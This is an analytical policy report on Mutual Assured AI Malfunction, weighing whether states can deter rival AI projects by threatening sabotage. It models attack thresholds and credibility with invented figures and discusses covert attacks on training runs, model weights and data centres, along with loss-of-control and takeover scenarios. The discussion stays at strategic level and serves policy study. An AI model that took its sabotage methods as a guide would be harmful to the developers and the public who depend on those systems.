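# Deterring AI Projects When Sabotage Might Fail: Denial and Threat Compared

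## What do deterrence by denial and deterrence by threat mean for an AI project?

Deterrence means persuading another party not to do something by making the act look worse to them than holding back. Governments have mostly used the word about wars and nuclear weapons, but since 2025 some strategists have applied it to artificial intelligence. A state that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it, by hacking its computers or bombing its data centres, and hope that the rival holds back. The rival can respond by hiding or fortifying the project to persuade the other state that an attack would be wasted effort.

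In this report, the builder is the state whose AI project is threatened, together with the firms that work under its protection. The threatener is the state that says or implies it will attack the project if work on it continues. A country can be both at once, as the United States and China each are in the case most writers have in mind.

### Denial, punishment and credibility

The theory comes from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union had the stronger ground forces in Western Europe. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, separated denial from punishment in a Princeton monograph of January 1959, and in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) he tried to bring deterrence and defence into one framework. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, writes that denial rests on the capability to stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment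 on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Strong forces on the border deter by denial because the invader expects to gain nothing, while a nuclear arsenal deters by punishment because the invader may well take the land but will lose cities for it.

*Deterrence by Denial* (Royal Australian Navy, 2025) quotes a broader definition from 1960 that does not mention territory. It defines denial as "having the capability to deny the other party any gains", which applies to an AI project as easily as to an invasion. Denial works by influencing the attacker's "estimate of the probability of gaining his objective", a phrase quoted in Gallagher's *State of Deterrence by Denial* (2019).

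Snyder kept deterrence apart from defence. Defence reduces what an enemy is able to do, while deterrence works on what the enemy intends. Yamashita gives a formula, from the political scientist Alexander George, for the sum that the deterred side does in its head. Deterrence is likely to succeed when that side believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the deterring side responds, C is the cost to the side that acts, R is the damage it expects to suffer, and B is the benefit it is after. The right-hand side has an oddity. It counts the benefit only where no response comes, as though every response also cancelled the gain. For denial that is about right. For punishment it is too simple, because an invader under nuclear attack may still be holding the land. The formula also has a single letter for two things, whether a response comes and whether it works, and with AI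 projects a good deal of the trouble lies between them.

A threat deters an AI project only if it is credible, meaning that the builder believes the threatener is both able and willing to attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, makes the same distinction between capability and will in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Capability is the technical means to carry out a threat, and will is the resolve to do so despite the losses the threatener would suffer as a result. Yamashita adds that the deterring side must communicate both. Excellent cyber weapons give a threatener no credibility if the builder has never heard of them, and a good bluffer may be credible without having the capability.

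### The proposal to threaten AI projects

The best-known version of the idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

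Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if a state races towards superintelligence, its rivals will act to disable the project before it gets there, because their survival is at stake whether or not the state keeps control of the system. If it loses control, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may soon be able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines, pinpoint their mobile missile launchers or shoot down whatever they fire.

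They consider the matter urgent because AI development could speed up sharply. They use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research and development without human researchers, and they imagine 10,000 copies of one AI system, each doing world-class research at a hundred times human pace. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The first state to achieve this might keep its lead for years, or permanently.

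Not everyone accepts this forecast. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the proposal, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and they question whether either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the AI companies are wrong about this. Their answer does not show that the forecast is right, but one government with the means to attack taking the forecast seriously is enough to create a sabotage threat.

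Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mild to severe:

1. Espionage. Intelligence services read developers' workplace messages and get into their phones and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage. An insider, perhaps under blackmail, tampers with the training data or with a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned). Hackers make chips fail more often, or quietly spoil a training run so that the finished system disappoints.
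3. Overt cyberattack. Hackers delete code, or go for a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, in a way the builder can hardly miss.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that feed them. The three authors think these are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, meaning attacks on many data centres at once and threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

They want both sides to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. MIRI adds that a threatener unsure the lower rungs will work has to try them to learn whether it needs the higher ones.

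### Denial in both directions

In Snyder's terms, threatening to wreck an AI project is deterrence by denial, because denial means making the act fail. MIRI classes it that way too. The strategy becomes punishment only on the ladder's top rung, where the threatener targets assets outside the project, so that even a builder whose AI succeeded would end up worse off for having built it. Calling the threatener's strategy "deterrence by threat" and the builder's "deterrence by denial" is therefore natural but at best half right in Snyder's terms.

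Hiding and hardening are denial as well, aimed at the attack. Concealment keeps a rival from learning where a project is, how far it has come or what it can do. Hardening makes a known target harder to damage or quicker to repair, by fortification, cybersecurity, spare capacity or backups. Neither hurts the threatener. What they lower is its hope of achieving anything. (Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that builders can get far with this, since no one can at present defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles.)

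| Who deters | Whom | From doing what | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener | The builder | Pressing on with the AI project | Sabotage makes the project likely to fail |
| The builder | The threatener | Attacking the project | Concealment and hardening make the attack likely to fail |

Snyder's usage classes a strike by its effect on the project, so a missile strike on a data centre counts as denial even on another country's soil. This may still seem strange, because the word suggests walls and garrisons. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, explains that strategists inherited it from two traditions. Naval writers, from Alfred Thayer Mahan and Julian Corbett onwards, used it for disrupting an enemy's freedom to move at sea, and thought of it as defensive. Cold War theorists of coercion, including Snyder, used it for frustrating an adversary's objectives, and had no strong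 view on whether the means should be defensive or offensive. One recent author places denial on one's own territory and punishment on the adversary's, but Zilincik finds little basis for that distinction in the coercion literature.

Denial and punishment overlap, and Snyder himself, as Yamashita quotes him, ruled out "an absolutely sharp distinction" between them. A strike that destroys billions of dollars' worth of chips hurts the builder even if the project recovers, which is a kind of punishment. A cyberattack on a power plant may halt a training run and also cut off a town's electricity.

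The distinction between denial and punishment is still useful in practice. Credible denial is generally considered more stable and less escalatory than punishment, but MIRI notes that it may be too weak to deter unless it nearly guarantees that the project will fail. A state that doubts its sabotage can do this will be tempted to make the most severe threats, and will start to threaten the country as well as the project.

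### Prevention and nuclear retaliation

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack with one that would ruin the attacker. For Hendrycks and colleagues, the two are alike because rivals remain vulnerable to each other. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would like a similar understanding against fortifying giant data centres. Critics dispute whether such a standoff would be stable.

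MAIM works differently from MAD, however. Under MAD, punishment comes after the forbidden act and does nothing to undo it, whereas sabotage under MAIM is supposed to stop the builder before it finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford and Delaney had faulted MAIM for lacking the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks on which MAD relies. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither. A builder that expects its training runs to go wrong has a reason to hesitate, even if it could not prove who was responsible.

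The reply is fair, but it depends heavily on how well the attack works. A large nuclear arsenal can deter even if most of it fails, because the few warheads that arrive do unbearable harm. Sabotage that destroys only a tenth of a project's chips leaves the builder with the other nine-tenths. In Yamashita's comparison, drawn from Snyder, the expected damage from punishment is high, and its weak point is the probability that it comes at all, since a government may be unwilling to launch a nuclear strike that invites another in return. On MAIM's lower rungs, the weak point is instead the damage. A government may be quite willing to order a quiet cyberattack, but neither it nor the builder can be sure how much the attack would accomplish.

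### Four separate doubts

To say that a sabotage threat might fail is to say several things at once, and they call for different evidence.

The threatener may not detect the project in time, or at all. AI developers tend to improve all of a system's abilities together, so a model meant to write better software is likely to be better at AI research too. MIRI points out that the developers themselves cannot predict how capable the next model will be, and a foreign intelligence service has to judge from outside the project. A builder can also advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Experts disagree on how long a threatener would have to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, but one of the critics they answer thinks it could be days or weeks.

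Even after finding the project, the threatener's leaders may lack the will to attack it. A covert operation has few consequences for them if nobody traces it. But MIRI sees reason to doubt that a government would go through with a missile strike on a rival great power, because the strike would be overt, cause diplomatic damage and risk escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness about whether it would attack can help the threatener. They cite American generals who have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and observe that no rival seems keen to find out how destructive it would have to be.

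An attack may miss its target or hit too little of it. A project's compute (its AI chips and the data centres that house them) can be spread over many sites with different hardware and operators. Malicious code that cripples one site may not reach the next before engineers notice and cut the power. MIRI expects that missile and drone attacks would also have trouble reaching enough sites.

Finally, the damage may be temporary. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version if someone spoils a run. MIRI concludes that sabotage is likely to delay a project without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful because they think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. How much delay is enough depends on what the threatener needs the time for. The threatener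 also has to make a damage assessment, estimating from outside the project how much it destroyed and how long repair will take.

The success probability (s) combines the doubts about effect and duration. It is the chance that an attack, once made, stops the project or delays it long enough to matter. It doesn't include the chance that the threatener detects the project or the chance that it then decides to attack, so the builder has to multiply all three to estimate its risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the builder puts the chance of detection at 90 per cent, the chance that a threatener who has found the project orders an attack at 70 per cent, and s at 30 per cent. Its chance of losing the project, or enough time to matter, is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 19 per cent. George's single p, applied to an AI project, is a product of this kind.

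The threatener has fewer probabilities to estimate than the builder. When its leaders meet to decide, they have already found the project and they control whether to order sabotage, so they will argue about s, the chance that sabotage succeeds. If they think s is low, they are less likely to order it, so the builder cannot estimate how likely they are to act without first guessing what they believe about s.

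## Why is a threat hard to believe when the attack might fail?

If the builder carries on, a government that has threatened sabotage must still decide whether to attack. If attacking would leave that government worse off than doing nothing, the builder has little reason to believe the threat, however strongly it is worded. The odds of success therefore affect whether the builder believes the threat in the first place.

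### The attack threshold

Let B be the value to the threatener of stopping the project. K is the cost of attacking, which the threatener pays whether or not the attack works. It includes the builder's retaliation and the loss of whatever access the threatener's hackers had to the builder's systems. F is the extra cost of failing, which leaves the threatener facing an alerted and angrier rival. Since the attack succeeds with probability s and fails with probability 1 − s, the threatener can expect to gain

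sB − (1 − s)F − K

Attacking pays when this is greater than zero, that is, when s(B + F) is greater than K + F. The attack threshold (s*), the lowest success probability at which attacking is worth its cost, is therefore

s* = (K + F) / (B + F)

Suppose that B is 100, K is 30 and F is 20, in arbitrary units. The threshold is then 50/120, or about 0.42. If the threatener's leaders estimate s at 0.3, they expect to lose 14 by attacking (30 − 14 − 30), so their threat is empty. If they estimate it at 0.6, they expect to gain 22 (60 − 8 − 30), so the threat is real. The table shows variations on this case, also with invented figures.

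| Situation | B | K | F | s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.42 |
| Failure costs nothing extra | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cyberattack that nobody traces | 100 | 5 | 20 | 0.21 |
| Missile strike on a great power | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Threatener has less to gain from stopping the project | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Threatener believes its survival is at stake | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.05 |

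If an attack takes almost nothing to carry out, a government has little reason to hold back, even when success is very unlikely. Karl Mueller makes this point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND, an American research organisation. He thinks that some ways of attacking AI targets would need only a very small investment.

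B may be smaller than advocates of MAIM suppose. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, expecting that China would put it to better use. They would then want spies in American laboratories, and sabotage would get in the way. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one, which would give it less reason to sabotage the project.

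For Wildeford and Delaney, though, the biggest problem is K, the loss the threatener expects from attacking. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and they expect a missile attack on a data centre to be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 10,000 units for the threatener, even a 1 per cent chance of it adds 100 to K, and a threatener who would gain only 100 from a successful attack (B) would not attack even if success were certain. The builder also has some control over K. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage of its AI projects.

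They go on to argue that a threatener without enough confidence in its attack cannot make a credible threat. I agree, but "enough" may be much less than their comparison with nuclear weapons implies. In the first case, a threatener needs only a 42 per cent chance of success, and only 5 per cent if it believes its survival is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's continued existence implies that B is enormous. However, a builder that expects so much from its project has more reason to retaliate for losing it, so K is likely to rise with B.

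### Why the builder discounts the warning

The builder can attempt the same calculation. It knows what retaliation it has planned and can guess how badly the threatener wants the project stopped, so it can roughly estimate s*. It then has to work out what the threatener believes about s. Asking would not help, because a threatener would give the same answer whether or not it was bluffing.

The standard analysis of this difficulty is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why governments ever fight when a negotiated settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Fearon argues that each government has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, which prevents them from resolving their ignorance of each other's strength by sharing what they know. A state may exaggerate its strength or resolve to win concessions, or conceal its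 strength so that the other side cannot prepare.

Fearon illustrates this with a simple model. One state decides how much to take from a second, which then accepts the loss or fights. Before the first state moves, the second can announce what it would fight for. Fearon shows that if the second state is no worse off for making the announcement, the first learns nothing from it, and the risk of war is the same as if the second had kept quiet. If one announcement did persuade the first state to take less, every state in the second position would make it, whatever it intended, and the first state would have no reason to heed it.

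A threatener that says it can wreck an AI project is in much the same position as the second state. If s is 0.3, it wants the builder to stop just as much as it would if s were 0.6, so it will claim that s is 0.6.

Honest warnings can also be dismissed as bluffs. On 18 July 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it made little impression on the Germans because they knew that Russia had every reason to sound determined.

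That was a misjudgement of will. Fearon's better example of doubts about capability is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to well over 100 per cent, so at least one side was wrong. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It was also willing to compromise, and might have obtained a settlement by convincing Russia that Russia was weaker than it thought. But Russia would not have taken Japan's word for it, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have stopped the plan from working. Anyone who threatens sabotage using secret access to a rival's data centres has both of these problems.

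A state threatening sabotage also lacks much of the relevant information because the other side holds it, a problem Japan had to a lesser degree. The threatener knows which systems its hackers have entered, but the builder knows how good its backups are and how quickly its engineers could move the work elsewhere. Fearon points out that a state in this position should distrust its own estimate, since it leaves out whatever the other side knows. Thirty years later, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he adds that the possibility of cyber penetration should make a state less confident about almost any complex military operation, because it can't be sure that an adversary isn't already inside its own systems.

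The threatener decides whether to attack based on its estimate of s, which may be far from the truth. A builder with excellent secret backups may dismiss the threat because it knows an attack would achieve little. But the threatener, unaware of the backups, may put s at 0.6 and attack. Secret defences can therefore make an attack less effective without discouraging it.

Fearon's remedy is a costly signal, one that a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to send. Merely spending money is not enough in the first case, because a bluffer would pay more than an honest threatener to be believed. Suppose that a threatener who convinces the builder gets the full 100 without attacking. With s at 0.6, the threatener could have attacked anyway and expected 22, so convincing the builder is worth another 78. With s at 0.3, the threatener is bluffing and would not have attacked, so convincing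 the builder is worth the whole 100.

Signals that make a threat believable tend to create a real risk of fighting, because a state that is ready to fight is more willing to take that risk than one that is bluffing. Fearon warns that sending such signals may therefore make war more likely.

### Weapons that lose their value when shown

The obvious way to prove a capability is to show it. A government can parade its missiles, or test-fire one in view of foreign satellites, and the rest of the arsenal still works just as well. The builder may respond by digging bunkers, but knowing about the missiles does not let it make them useless.

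Cyber weapons are different because demonstrating one can make it ineffective. According to Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), they rely largely on "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws the defender does not yet know about, and a demonstration gives the flaw away. War on the Rocks' *Swaggering in Cyberspace* says threats have the same problem, because successful coercion involves spelling out the pain to come, and an enemy who hears the details is likely to fix the flaw. A demonstration might prove that s was 0.6 but reduce it to 0.2.

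This problem tends to be worse for more effective weapons. A government can announce that it is able to flood a company's website with traffic, because the method is well known and announcing it doesn't stop it from working. But a hidden route into the machines that train a rival's most advanced model works only while the builder is unaware of it. The capabilities that would give the threatener a high s are therefore the hardest to threaten with, and the builder hears mostly about those the threatener can do without.

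Scholars have been pessimistic about cyber threats in general. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, ask whether the classic theory of coercion applies to computer networks. In that theory, the target must know that it is suffering because of something it is doing and that the suffering will end if it stops. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, summarise the argument that cyberattacks fit these conditions badly and are therefore less likely to coerce. They also cite research, including 2015 work by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, on how the difficulty of identifying attackers makes networks well suited to clandestine action. The secrecy that helps an attacker carry out sabotage makes it harder to use sabotage as a threat.

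Timing also makes a threat hard to believe. Borghard and Lonergan observe in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that a cyber option may not exist when a government wants to use it, and that its effects are uncertain even when it does. They are writing about retaliation, but a government threatening an AI project would have the same problem. It might have a way into a data centre in March and lose it in June because of a routine software update, even if the builder never noticed the intrusion.

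*Swaggering in Cyberspace* challenges the common view that cyber coercion does not work, and another article in War on the Rocks complains that people discuss the subject separately from the wider debate about whether coercion works at all. The complaint has some merit, since threats of bombing and economic sanctions often fail too, but a secret vulnerability is still hard to display.

Vićić and colleagues offer a more substantial reply, a mathematical model in which hidden sabotage helps to coerce a state without any threat of sabotage. In the model, a government judges its project's chance of success from its own test results, which a rival secretly makes worse. The government also faces continuing burdens because of the project, such as sanctions, and may conclude that success is too unlikely to justify them.

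The main example is Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Some estimates put normal failures at up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges, but perhaps more than 20 per cent failed, while the monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong. The Iranians shut down large blocks of machines and dismissed scientists. AI projects might be vulnerable to something similar, since a builder could save billions of dollars on compute by giving up.

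But in the model, the effect fades as the target comes to suspect that a rival can sabotage its project. A government that expects sabotage blames bad results on its enemies and regains confidence in its own engineers. In the extreme case, the saboteur is no better off than if it had never been able to sabotage the project, but it must continue because stopping would embolden the target further.

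This is awkward for MAIM, which depends on builders expecting sabotage. A builder that has heard the threat may blame a disappointing model on foreign hackers and try again, whereas an unsuspecting builder might have become discouraged. The threatener can still rely on real damage, but the more it advertises its abilities, the less it can gain from the builder's doubts about its own work.

Missiles avoid the demonstration problem, but using them has far greater downsides. On the figures in the table, a missile strike with an 80 per cent chance of success is not worth making, because its threshold is 83 per cent. An untraced cyberattack with a 30 per cent chance is worth making, because its threshold is 21 per cent. The threatener would therefore use the cyberattack more readily than the missiles, but the builder can see only the missiles.

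### Does it matter who attacked?

An untraced attack carries little risk of retaliation because the builder does not know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney nevertheless count poor attribution among MAIM's weaknesses. They think advanced AI could make attacks even harder to trace, for instance by imitating another country's coding style and patterns of communication. They also imagine an attack by a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator for the victim to punish.

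Hendrycks and Khoja reply that preventive sabotage needs neither attribution nor retaliation, and theirs is the better argument here, at least for covert attacks. The builder has to identify the attacker in order to hit back, and if it can't, K stays low for the threatener. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from the builder's side. He writes that an adversary that expects to stay hidden may be very difficult to deter by threatening retaliation. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less, so a low K may come with a low s.

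Anonymity does have a drawback when the threatener wants the builder to change course. If nobody claims responsibility, the builder may not connect the damage to a particular demand or know how to make the attacks stop. Vićić and colleagues describe a model by Joseph (2025) that offers one answer. In it, a state cannot tell which of several possible enemies are attacking it, but it still learns to avoid certain behaviour because attacks regularly follow, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a signal with food. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja, but such learning takes repetition, and a fast-moving AI project might not leave time for many attacks.

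The dispute over reliability is separate, and neither side gives a value for s. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax" and that protecting everything would take effort away from competing. Wildeford and Delaney stress that a builder can reconstruct a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that work on better algorithms does not depend on a particular building. Both accounts could be right, because an attacker can get into a project without stopping it. How often cyberattacks stop a project is an empirical question.

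### Ways to restore belief

To make the builder believe its threat, a threatener can try to raise s or to show that it will attack even at poor odds.

Having several independent means of attack raises s. Suppose a threatener has three, each with a 0.3 chance of stopping the project. The chance that all of them fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.66. This is well above the threshold of 0.42, although no single attack reaches it. If the threatener demonstrates one method and the builder then blocks it, the remaining two have a combined chance of 0.51, which is still above the threshold.

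It is hard, however, to find methods of attack that are truly independent. Three ways of corrupting a training run may all fail against a builder that keeps good backups, and three routes into a data centre may all rely on the same piece of software. Each method also needs its own specialists and constant upkeep, and using several at once gives the builder more to retaliate for. Hendrycks and Khoja think that at least the preparation would meet little political resistance, since military cyber commands prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when the stakes are low.

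Limited attacks can show resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states respond to a determined builder with escalating interventions, which would show growing alarm and a willingness to go further. MIRI, otherwise sceptical of the proposal, accepts that escalating step by step might persuade the builder to take the threatener seriously. A successful limited attack also provides evidence of capability, which an announcement cannot do.

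A demonstration attack uses up the access it relied on, and the builder's engineers will start looking for the threatener's remaining access. The threatener must also reveal that it was responsible, which gives up the anonymity that kept K low. If the attack fails, the builder will probably lower its estimate of s, and the threatener would have done better not to attack. Even a successful attack is only limited evidence that the threatener would carry out a more serious one, since a government that is willing to corrupt some files may still be unwilling to bomb a data centre.

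Builders may also get used to sabotage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reviewed cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 and found that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides carried on at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and the players had no real data centres at risk.

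A public commitment works by making it expensive to back down. Fearon lists domestic political costs among the usual ways of making an announcement credible, along with building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and supporting troops abroad. If A is the price that leaders would pay at home for failing to carry out a threat, they will attack whenever the expected result is better than −A. The threshold falls to

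s* = (K + F − A) / (B + F)

If A is 20 and the other figures are the same as in the first case, the value of s above which the threatener would attack drops from 0.42 to 0.25. A threatener with s at 0.3 would now attack, because attacking brings an expected loss of 14, while backing down brings a certain loss of 20. It has made its threat credible by ensuring that, if the builder doesn't give way, it expects to lose whether or not it attacks.

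Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, discusses commitments of this kind mainly as a way for a builder to promise retaliation, but the drawbacks he describes also apply to a threatener. A precise red line lets an opponent go right up to it safely, when a vaguer warning might have kept the opponent further away. Leaders also dislike giving up flexibility. Mueller observes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out threats of this sort over the past decade, and builders will have noticed this.

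Publicly promising to sabotage a project has two further drawbacks. The government cannot plausibly deny the attack afterwards, which raises K again. Publicity may also make it harder for the builder to give way. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an American government negotiating under a Chinese sabotage threat could look weak at home and be accused of giving in to blackmail.

The most drastic option is to take the decision away from the leaders. Mueller calls automation the ultimate way to make a retaliatory threat credible, and recalls nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's imagined doomsday machine, which would respond without human involvement. In a milder version, military commanders would have standing orders to attack once they saw certain signs of a forbidden project. Either arrangement could remove most of the doubt about the will to attack, provided the builder knew of it and believed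 nobody would call off the attack at the last moment.

It is hard to decide what should trigger an automatic attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney find nothing comparable in AI development, where progress is gradual and easy for outsiders to misjudge. A machine or a commander acting on such evidence might attack an ordinary project by mistake, and no political leader would be in a position to stop it. Automation also does not make the attack more likely to succeed. If s is 0.3, the threatener still loses 14 on average each time the mechanism goes off, and a builder that is certain of being attacked still has a 70 per cent chance of keeping its project. Whether the builder would continue depends on how much it hopes to gain.

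## When does an uncertain threat still deter the builder?

The threat deters the builder when stopping looks better than continuing, which can happen even if neither side is sure that an attack would work. Stopping means giving up whatever the builder hoped to gain from the project, while a builder that continues may finish, or may spend the money and then lose the project to an attack. The choice also depends heavily on what else the builder could lose.

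### The builder's sum

Let G be what the builder gains by finishing, and C the project's cost, which it pays whatever happens. Let a be the chance, in the builder's judgement, that the threatener attacks, and q the chance that the threatener attacks and succeeds. P is any punishment beyond the loss of the project, such as damage to the national power grid. The builder suffers P whenever an attack comes, even if the project survives. Continuing beats stopping when

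(1 − q)G − C − aP > 0

The builder does not know what the threatener with an attack threshold of 0.42 believes about s, but suppose the builder considers every value between 0.2 and 0.7 equally likely. About 57 per cent of that range is above the threshold, so a is about 0.57. The average s above the threshold is about 0.56, so q is 0.57 × 0.56, or about 0.32.

If the prize G is 100 and the cost C is 10, the builder expects to gain 58 by continuing (68 − 10). Sabotage alone would deter it only if q reached 0.90, at which point the expected prize would just cover the cost. But even if an attack were certain, q would reach only 0.70 at the top of the range. The threatener must therefore add a punishment P of about 103 (58.4 ÷ 0.567), slightly more than the whole prize.

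*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models how coalitions deter attackers and uses a similar cutoff. An adversary goes ahead if the chance of a response is below the adversary's benefit divided by the sum of that benefit and the loss a response would cause. With the builder's net gain of 90 and possible loss of 10, the cutoff is 90/(90 + 10), or 0.90 again.

Heavier punishment has a drawback for the threatener, because the builder is likely to retaliate harder for a ruined power grid than for a ruined training run. If this raises K, the threatener's own cost of attacking, from 30 to 50, the threshold rises to 0.58, a falls to about 0.23, and the P needed to deter rises to about 322. A punishment that hurts both sides equally weakens deterrence in this example. If it adds 20 to K and inflicts a P of 20, the builder's expected gain from continuing rises from 58 to 70,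 because an attack is much less likely.

| What the builder believes | a | q | Expected gain from continuing if P is 0 | P needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s is 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 90 | No amount is enough |
| s is between 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 58 | 103 |
| The same range, but K is 50 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 75 | 322 |
| s is 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 30 | 30 |

These invented figures assume that the threatener is certain to find the project and estimates s accurately. If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, the P needed in the second row rises from 103 to about 121. A builder with secret backups may know that s is really only 0.2. The threatener is just as likely to attack, but q falls to 0.11 and the P needed rises to about 139.

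The cost of the project also matters. If C were 70, the risk of sabotage in the second row would deter the builder without any punishment. But money already spent does not affect the decision, because stopping will not recover it. A builder that has spent 8 of its 10 can save only 2 by stopping, so q would have to reach 0.98 to deter it. A threat is therefore most likely to work before the builder has paid for its chips and data centres.

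### Losing the project either way

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat would deter a builder. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting AI development leaves a state essentially as badly off as a successful attack would, since it loses the programme either way.

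In the builder's calculation, stopping leaves it with 0 and successful sabotage leaves it with −10, the wasted cost of the project. Continuing gives it a 68 per cent chance of the prize. The argument is therefore strong when the project is cheap compared with the prize, and weaker when the project is expensive and the prize is modest. It doesn't apply to attacks that do harm beyond the project.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why doubt deters more strongly in a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike is worth making only if the prize is greater than

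(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, I is a fixed cost, and D is the destruction that follows if it doesn't. Let I be 10 and let π be 0.68, the same as the builder's chance of finishing. If D is 1,000, the prize must exceed 477. A builder that faces sabotage without further punishment has no D, only a wasted investment, so any prize above 15 is enough. The odds of failure are the same in both cases, but failure costs far less.

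The same paper argues that waiting is safe in a nuclear standoff but unsafe in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The side that holds back may be dominated by the side that doesn't. The builder's calculation above values stopping at zero, which is too high if a rival then finishes first. Suppose the builder would lose 100 if that happened. It would suffer this loss after stopping and also after successful sabotage, so finishing is now worth 200 to it, and the P needed to deter it rises from 103 to about 224.

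The threatener can also make stopping more attractive. If the builder receives something worth 30 for stopping, the P needed falls to about 50. MIRI recommends research on combining threats with inducements, including credible assurances that the benefits of AI will be shared. The most valuable inducement might be the threatener's own restraint. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reasons that if China feared superintelligence enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, do not count MAIM as racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides. The builder must still be able to check that the threatener has stopped, since a secret project would turn the gain of 30 into a loss.

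Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that a side able to reach superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, which gives that side something like a veto over the other's strategy. A builder that believes this has a reason to hurry and will also discount the punishment. If a finished system could fend off punishment, the builder would suffer P only when sabotage had succeeded, and the P needed to deter it would rise from 103 to about 184.

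### Delay and failure

The calculations so far assume that the builder loses the entire prize if an attack succeeds, but sabotage is more likely to postpone a project than to end it. If the prize loses 10 per cent of its remaining value with each year of delay, then after two years it is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent of its original value, and the builder has lost 19 per cent.

A two-year delay does not deter this builder even if it is certain, since the project still yields 71 after costs (81 − 10). At this discount rate, a delay would have to last about 22 years to deter the builder by itself. With q at 0.32, the threatener would need a P of about 148 to compensate for such mild sabotage.

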